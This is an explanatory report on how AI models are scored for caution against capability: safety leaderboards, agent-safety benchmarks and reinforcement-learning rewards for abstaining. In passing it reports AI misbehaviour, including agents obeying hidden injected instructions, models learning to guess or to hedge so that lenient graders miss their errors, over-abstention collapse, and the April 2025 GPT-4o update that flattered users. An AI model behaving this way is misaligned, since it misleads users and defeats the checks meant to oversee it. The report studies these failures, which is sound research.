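One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. The table adds two models to the earlier example of 100 factual questions. The number of right answers measures capability, and the number of wrong answers, where fewer is better, measures caution.

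| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| Careful | 55 | 10 | 35 | Yes |
| Middling | 50 | 15 | 35 | No |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | Yes |

Bold gets the most questions right and Careful makes far fewer errors, so neither dominates the other. Careful does dominate Middling, which has fewer right answers and more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, Careful scores 55 − 10L and Middling scores 50 − 15L, so Careful scores higher for any penalty. A buyer can therefore reject Middling without deciding how much harm a wrong answer does.

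A model can be on the frontier without being worth recommending. The model that always abstains is on it because no other model in the table makes so few errors. A model can also be on the frontier without ranking first at any penalty. For example, no model in the table dominates a model with 57 right answers and 30 wrong ones, but Bold outscores it when L is below 0.3, and Careful outscores it when L is above 0.1.

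The frontier also depends on how the tester measures caution. If the tester counts wrong answers, a model with 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions dominates Careful. It makes no more errors and gets 25 more questions right. But its hallucination rate is 50% (10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right), compared with 22% for Careful, so Careful would stay on the frontier in a chart of accuracy against hallucination rate.

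### Error rates at every threshold

Each model in the table is a single point, but a model that states its confidence could occupy many. Suppose Bold gives a confidence with each of its 100 answers. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, and works out what would have happened if Bold had given only the top 40, the top 65 and so on. Plotting the error rate among the answers given against the share of questions answered produces an error-coverage curve. Four points on Bold's curve might look like this:

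| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Error penalties at which this cut-off scores best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 2.1 to 19 |
| 65 | 55 | 10 | 15% | 0.25 to 2.1 |
| 80 | 58 | 22 | 28% | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | Below 0.11 |

When Bold answers only 65 questions, its results are the same as Careful's. The two could be equally knowledgeable models with different settings, but the frontier alone would not show this. A company with access to Bold's confidence in each answer could make it behave like Careful by withholding its 35 least confident answers.

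A model whose curve is below another's at every level of coverage can match or beat that model whatever the penalty. When two curves cross, the better model depends on how many questions the user needs answered. The curve shows what a model could do with a well-set threshold, but users get the behaviour the developer chose, so a tester should also mark the point where the released model operates.

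### HELM and Artificial Analysis

Stanford researchers introduced the HELM project in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) to make language models more transparent. Its software measures accuracy and other qualities, such as efficiency and bias, according to Stanford CRFM's project documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. HELM also has separate flagship leaderboards for capabilities and safety, according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms.

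The safety leaderboard, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), is itself a composite that averages five tests, so good results on some risks can hide a failure on another. Three of the tests consist only of harmful prompts or attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. A model that refused every request should get full marks on those three, and so at least 60 out of 100 overall. Only XSTest, which makes up a fifth of the average, checks for needless refusals.

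The safety score also depends on how hard the tester tries to get around a model's refusals. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models harmful requests from the HarmBench test, then repeated the test with text designed to defeat their safeguards. Scores fell by 26% on average. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from second place to fourth, behind GPT-4o mini and the small open model Llama 3 8B.

Kaiyom and colleagues warn that the leaderboard can't certify a model as safe, and that the top models' high scores suggested the tests might soon be too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab's pages *XSTest*, *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* now list four of the five tests as saturated, and HELM no longer adds tests that could replace them. A safety axis can do little to distinguish models when most of them score near the maximum.

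Artificial Analysis publishes separate charts of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score for AA-Omniscience. In the autumn results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Any model that beat one of these three on accuracy or hallucination rate did worse than it on the other. In Carbon's case, only Argon had a lower hallucination rate, and Argon must have been less accurate, because otherwise its net score would have been higher than Carbon's.

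The company also plots net score against the Intelligence Index and highlights the "most attractive quadrant", where models do well on both. Its charts of net score against cost and against model size include a Pareto line, but this one does not. Someone has to choose the quadrant's two boundaries. The axes also overlap because AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, so the chart does not cleanly compare caution with capability.

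### A reliability score that leaves out safety

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models on 165 tasks for a general assistant, from a benchmark called GAIA, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, and also tried rewording the instructions, making some tools fail and changing data formats. They then calculated 12 metrics covering four properties:

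- Consistency is how similar repeated runs are.
- Robustness is how well the agent copes with changes and faults.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success.
- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks constraints, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall reliability score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because the worst violations are rare, and averaging would hide them. They report safety separately and treat any decline in it as violating a hard constraint.

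Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that does severe harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest scores 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, this agent would lose only 0.0025 points compared with one that never broke a constraint.

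Keeping safety separate solves that problem, but the safety score still combines frequency with severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and an agent that does severe harm in 1% both score 0.99, though most buyers would much prefer the first. To tell them apart, a buyer would need the separate frequency and severity metrics that Rabanser and colleagues also report.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Newer models broke constraints much less often, and most violations had low or medium severity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Because a language model judged the violations, some of these findings could reflect the judge's mistakes.

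Newer models were generally better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the newest were worse. This matters because error-coverage curves depend on that ability. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its curve is flat. Withholding any share of its work would leave the error rate at 40%, because its confidence is the same for successes and failures.

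### How frontiers grow

A frontier doesn't pick a winner, and the more measures a tester adds, the fewer models it rules out. Suppose 20 models have independent random scores on two measures, with no ties. Rank them on capability. The model in position k is on the frontier only if it has the best caution score among the top k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is therefore

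1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

With a third measure, the model in position k must be on the frontier of the top k for the other two measures to be on the overall frontier. The expected size of that smaller frontier is Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, so the model's probability of being on it is Hₖ/k. Adding these probabilities for all 20 positions gives an expected total of about 7.3 models. The same method gives about 11 models for four measures, and 19.7 for ten. A reader who compared 20 such models on as many measures as the Intelligence Index contains could expect to rule out none, or perhaps one.

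Models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on others, which makes the frontier smaller than it would be if scores were independent. A strict trade-off between caution and capability would have the opposite effect and put every model on the frontier. Measurement error can also keep a model there, since a lead of a tenth of a point on one measure is enough.

A tester could reduce the frontier to a ranking, for example by measuring how far each model is from a perfect result of 100 right answers and no wrong ones. Bold is missing 40 right answers and has 40 wrong ones, so its distance is √(40² + 40²), or 56.6. Careful's is √(45² + 10²), or 46.1, so Careful ranks first. But if the tester counts each missing right answer double, the distances become 89.4 for Bold and 90.6 for Careful, and Bold ranks first. The ranking still depends on weights, but the formula makes them harder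 to see. Averaging the error rate along an error-coverage curve has a similar effect, because it weights every level of coverage equally, including levels that a particular user would never choose.

### A minimum standard before ranking

A tester can set a minimum standard for caution and rank the models that meet it on capability alone, which avoids trading one for the other point by point. If the standard allows at most 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, Careful ranks first, Middling second and the model that always abstains last, while Bold doesn't qualify. If it allows 40, Bold ranks first. If it allows 5, only the model that always abstains qualifies.

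The limit can therefore decide the winner, just as an error penalty can. It also treats models with 19 and 21 errors very differently and gives no credit for caution beyond the minimum. Careful's developer could raise the model's rank score by making it answer more questions until it reached 20 errors. A minimum standard works best where no gain in capability could justify exceeding a certain level of risk.

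The tester also needs enough data to know whether a model meets the standard. A model with no observed violations could still have a violation rate above zero, and Lonkar recommends applying the limit to a statistical upper bound on the error rate. If n independent tasks produce no violations, the 95% upper bound r satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

A perfect record on the 26 customer service tasks in the Princeton work would give an upper bound of about 11% on the violation rate. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 tasks without a violation, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299. Repeating the same 26 tasks wouldn't fully make up for having so few, because the runs wouldn't be independent.

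Lonkar treats the limits, like the weights in a composite, as decisions about the risk of a particular application, so the organisation using the model is a natural choice to set them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into normal use. They would demand more of agents that work unattended than of coding assistants whose users check every change. Readers of a public leaderboard use both kinds of agent, so one limit won't suit them all. A practical solution would be to publish the underlying scores for every model and let readers set their own limits.

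A buyer has less reason to set a strict limit on risks that fall on people who never chose the model. In aviation, a regulator sets the requirements. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a rate that no test of a few hundred tasks could verify.

AI developers currently set many of their own standards in published safety frameworks. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks, but found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A leaderboard couldn't apply a framework without a numerical threshold, and a developer that set its own would have a commercial interest in choosing one its model could meet.

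### When a safety score tracks capability

Separate scores for caution and capability are useful only if they measure different things. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the single dimension that explained most of the variation in the results. They calculated rank correlations between this score and the results of many safety tests. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

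| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | +0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
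| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. On a chart of TruthfulQA against capability, the most capable models would tend to look the safest, and there would seem to be little trade-off. Replacing TruthfulQA with the sycophancy test would reverse that impression.

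A safety test that correlates highly with capability adds little information to a capability score. It may still measure safety, since capable models may really be better at avoiding misconceptions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety test also publish its correlation with capability.

The Princeton reliability score may partly reward accuracy, because it uses the Brier score to measure predictability. On a test of general knowledge, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between models' Brier scores and their accuracy, but only 0.20 between a measure of calibration error and accuracy. The Brier score tracks accuracy because even a perfectly calibrated model scores worse when its results are less certain. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence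 has an expected Brier score of 0.09, while one that succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% has 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. The more accurate agent still scores 0.15 higher on predictability and 0.05 higher on overall reliability, although Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of accuracy.

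### The audit of R-Judge

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that the answer can depend on how the tester scores the same responses. They audited four agent-safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model labels 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. They compared the results with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for 20 models released in 2024 and 2025.

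| R-Judge metric | What it counts | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | The average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records | +0.71 |
| Specificity | The share of safe records that the model labels safe | +0.16 |

Recognising unsafe behaviour in a record seems to draw on the knowledge that MMLU tests, while avoiding false alarms doesn't seem to. But specificity can't be the only measure of safety, because a model that called every record safe would get a perfect score.

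R-Judge's main metric, F1, has the opposite weakness. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labelled every record unsafe would catch all the unsafe ones and be right in 52.7% of its warnings, for an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy would give a model that labelled every record unsafe only 0.5.

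The audit also shows that a small sample can easily suggest a trade-off. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and safety on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models, so the later figure of 0.16 may change again with a larger sample. The researchers also ran each model only once per benchmark.

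### Safety benchmarks that disagree

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (May 2026), Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ODCV-Bench and AgentHarm. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints to reach a target. Higher scores in the table indicate less safe behavior.

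| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement among all four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), and the average for four random rankings is 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement.

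However, the InjecAgent ranking, one of the four, contained almost no information, because ten of the 11 models in that calculation failed no cases and Grok failed one in 50. The AgentDojo results are also odd. Every attack there succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none did on InjecAgent, which tests the same kind of risk. Li and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real because AgentDojo's simulated workplaces gave similar rankings. But a scoring error that affected every workplace would also produce similar rankings, so the similarity doesn't show that the vulnerability is real.

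Some disagreement between safety benchmarks is reasonable because they can test different risks. An agent that refuses to help a criminal may still obey instructions hidden in an email, and a buyer would want to know about both. Wang, Han and colleagues also found different rankings of 18 older models on three benchmarks, and say this doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid. But a single "safety" axis would depend heavily on which test the publisher chose, and a minimum standard would need a separate limit for each risk.

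A model can also score well on safety because it is incompetent. In the audit by Wang, Han and colleagues, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89, but it correctly labelled only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of the model's apparent caution may have been inability. Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that 24 report safety without any measure of useful work. They recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally good at harmless tasks, which would make it easier to distinguish an agent that holds back from one that can't do the work.

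## The same scoring used as a training reward

A leaderboard can publish caution and capability separately, but a training algorithm needs a single number to compare responses. In reinforcement learning, a grader gives each of the model's responses a score, called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including declining to answer, therefore trains the model to guess.

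### How a reward changes a model

In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The table shows the results for two groups of eight responses.

| Group of eight responses | Reward for right / abstained / wrong | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
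|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right, 4 abstained, 3 wrong | 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 right, 4 abstained, 3 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 right, 3 abstained, 1 wrong | 1 / 0 / −1 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −1.375 |

The binary reward discourages abstaining exactly as much as it discourages wrong answers. With a penalty for errors, the algorithm encourages abstaining in the first group, where the model is usually wrong, and discourages it in the second, where the model is usually right. If none of the eight answers is right, a binary reward gives them all 0 and the model doesn't change. So with binary rewards, the model learns to guess from questions on which a guess sometimes succeeds.

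A leaderboard has an effect only when people use it to choose between models or training methods, and those people can also look at other evidence. Ravikumar distinguishes between the training signal, the selection of models for release, and decisions about how to deploy a product. Changing a benchmark's scoring affects selection, but it affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark's questions, as they do with GSM8K.

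Some evidence suggests that ordinary reasoning training makes models less cautious. Ravikumar cites AbstentionBench (2025), in which Kirichenko and colleagues found that models with reasoning training were 24% worse at abstaining on average. That figure comes from only two pairs of models, which may also have differed in other ways, so experiments that change only the reward are more informative.

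### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a binary reward with one that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B when it could consult retrieved documents, with the three other sets averaged:

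| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| CRAG | Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| CRAG | Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| Other three | None | 34.0% | 57.6% | 8.4% | −23.6 |
| Other three | Binary reward | 49.5% | 50.4% | 0.1% | −0.9 |
| Other three | Three-way reward | 40.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 21.8 |

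The binary reward almost eliminated abstentions. It also produced the most accurate model, which a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked even though it gave twice as many wrong answers on CRAG as the model trained with the three-way reward.

The caution carried over to the other question sets, but accuracy fell more there, by about 9 points compared with 4 on CRAG. Without documents, the three-way reward lowered the average accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.7% before training to 18.6%, while wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems less similar to the training questions, Llama's accuracy rose slightly from 83.0% to 84.6% and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

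Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
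| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, but they judge balance by net score, which has the same 50% break-even confidence as that reward. With an error penalty of 3, which raises the break-even confidence to 75%, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does best. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that adjusting this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors. In its tests, moderate values reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

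### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give the usual one point for a correct answer, then subtract the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores −0.01.

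As with the score averaged over thresholds, the point for correctness removes any gain from giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. This no longer holds if the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right then receives 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives 0. The deliberate error scores higher whenever the honest answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues show that the method works with any bounded proper scoring rule if correctness has enough weight.

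The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some paragraphs to create uncertainty. They trained it separately on mathematics. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the binary reward and the second is for the reward with the Brier term.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
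| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the improvement in calibration partly carried over to new subjects. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the binary reward never trained the model to state its confidence. A separate classifier, trained to judge the binary model's answers, cut calibration error to 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the other six tests. This is almost as good as the method's result, but it requires running a second large model.

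The reward doesn't make the model abstain. The model still gets about 38% of HotpotQA questions wrong, and users avoid those errors only if they, or the software around the model, act on its stated confidence.

### Behavioural calibration

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model that abstains more or less often as the user requires. They first put a randomly chosen confidence threshold in each training question and set the error penalty to match, using the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed. The behavior of the model, Qwen3-4B, hardly changed with the threshold. It abstained too much even when the prompt set no penalty for errors.

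Wu and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to state its confidence and then applied the threshold outside the model. Averaging the threshold rewards over all thresholds gave the same combination of correctness and Brier score that *Beyond Binary Rewards* used. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the model got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% after training with an ordinary reward. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 79% to 90%. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but scored 71% on this measure, though Wu and colleagues had only prompted it to state its confidence.

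The effect partly carried over to SimpleQA, even though the model was trained only on mathematics. If it withheld answers with less than 50% confidence, it would choose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, up from 14% before training. But only about 6% of its answers were correct, so it must still have given wrong answers with at least 50% confidence on 40% or more of the questions. Its calibration error was 46 points, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45 but well above Grok 4's 31, though Wu and colleagues describe it as on par with both.

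### Why the stated threshold had no effect

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., October 2026) traced the failure largely to a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, the algorithm normally divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two responses in a group of four are wrong and two are abstentions. With a threshold of 50% the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and with a threshold of 90% they are −9, −9, 0 and 0. After the subtraction and division, both groups become −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the model can't learn from the ninefold difference in penalty. Only groups with all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep any of this information, and they were rare.

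He and colleagues removed the division, but the very large penalties at high thresholds made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds during training without changing the break-even confidence. Averaged over eight tests, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a 10% threshold and 49% at a 90% threshold. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the earlier threshold method, or with the three-way reward from *TruthRL*, barely changed their behaviour as the threshold rose. This is unsurprising for *TruthRL*, because its penalty never varied in training.

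The new method had little effect on the model's ability to answer correctly. When told to answer every question, the model got 57.4% of them right, compared with 58.2% after training with a binary reward.

An accuracy of 81% is below the 90% target in the prompt. The largest failures were on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, accuracy on attempted questions fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 points, about the same as for the model trained with the binary reward. The new model abstained more, but it couldn't pick out the few questions it would get right. It could do this on competition math problems, where wrong answers fell much faster than right ones as the threshold rose.

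Training for a stated threshold isn't clearly better than training for stated confidence. On a score that averages over thresholds, the confidence method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* did better with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 versus 0.214), and the threshold method did better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 versus 0.236).

### A model that stops answering

A penalty can also teach a model to abstain on everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen even though total abstention isn't the best strategy.

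Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and the error penalty is 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best strategy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of about 0.23 over the whole set. Answering everything earns about −1.48, and abstaining on everything earns 0. A model that starts by answering everything can therefore get most of the improvement by never answering. Because the model uses the same parameters for easy and hard questions, learning to abstain on the hard ones can make it abstain on the easy ones too.

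The model then has trouble recovering, because the size of each adjustment is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when a is 50%, but only about 0.008 when a is 0.8%. Developers often add a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the same factor shrinks its effect too. The average reward has also risen from a negative number to nearly 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

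Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer with 94–97% accuracy when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When they removed the reward for the hard questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

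They had chosen training questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they argue that the collapse requires this condition. The condition may not have held in *TruthRL*, where Llama's net score on CRAG with documents was slightly above zero before training. Their solution is to make the model answer every question during training, reward it for correctness and honest confidence, and apply a threshold only when people use the model. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

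Training can also cause excessive abstention that appears only on unfamiliar tasks. Wei and colleagues tested an older method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in every earlier attempt. After this training on CRAG, Llama abstained on 91% of GSM8K questions and answered 2% correctly, down from 83% before.

Two other methods adjust the reward to the question. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of being right. At p = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 and answering earns 0.3 on average. At p = 0.8, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. The method then corrects the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to the difficulty of each question, without requiring the user to specify a level of risk.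 Adapting to the question doesn't always help. When Wei and colleagues gave extra credit for abstaining on questions the model hadn't known before training, the net score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They think the estimates of what the model knew became outdated as it learned. *KARL* (2026) describes balancing usefulness against reducing false statements as an underexplored problem.

### Graders that are too strict or too lenient

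The reward depends on the grader as well as the formula. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. A rule-based grader can reject correct answers because of their wording. If it rejects enough of them, answering has a negative average reward, which is the condition for the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

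A lenient grader creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model always offers a guess but adds that it can't be certain. If the grader gives full credit when the guess is right but treats a share v of the wrong guesses as abstentions, the average reward for guessing is

p − (1 − p)(1 − v)L

If the grader misses a fraction v of hedged errors, the error penalty L effectively becomes (1 − v)L for hedged answers. With L = 1 and 60% of hedged errors missed, the penalty falls to 0.4 and the break-even confidence drops from 50% to 29%. If the grader misses all of them, the penalty disappears and the model learns to add a disclaimer to every guess.

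Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check, because a language model grader that gives credit for hedged text would weaken the incentive to state confidence honestly. Wei and colleagues had three different language models grade the final answers on CRAG, and the share marked wrong ranged only from 18.2% to 20.2%. That agreement is reassuring, but because all three graders are language models, they could miss the same hedged errors.

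### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For requests that could be dangerous, the reward has to combine two judgements about the same response. OpenAI used to train its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of this failing. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious.

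In August 2025, OpenAI described a replacement called safe-completions, which it had used to train GPT-5. One grader scores how well the response follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and a response can score high either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores.

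The table uses invented scores to compare the product with a plain average.

| Response to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Safe general overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

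Under the average, the dangerous instructions earn nearly as much as the curt refusal. If helpfulness counted for 60% of the score, the instructions would earn 0.60 and the refusal 0.46. Under the product, the instructions earn nothing, however helpful they are. The product also creates a much stronger incentive to improve on a curt refusal, since a safe overview earns six times as much as the refusal.

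Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying the two scores doesn't guarantee this. In the last row, a response with a minor violation earns slightly more than a fully safe overview because it is much more helpful. When the safety score is between 0 and 1, extra helpfulness can still make up for lost safety, as in a geometric mean. How often this matters depends on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline responses.

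To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with safe-completions and one with the older refusal training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The safe-completions version was safer on requests that could have legitimate or harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Across this experiment and a comparison of o3 with GPT-5, safe-completions also made the remaining violations less severe and safe responses more helpful.

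The experiment compares two training methods that also differed in the example responses the models learned from. Nobody trained a version that added the two scores, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also unbalance a reward by adding to it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered its users. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

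A longer account followed within days. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI said in *expanding on sycophancy* that it believed the changes together had weakened the influence of its main reward, and that this reward had previously kept flattery under control. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

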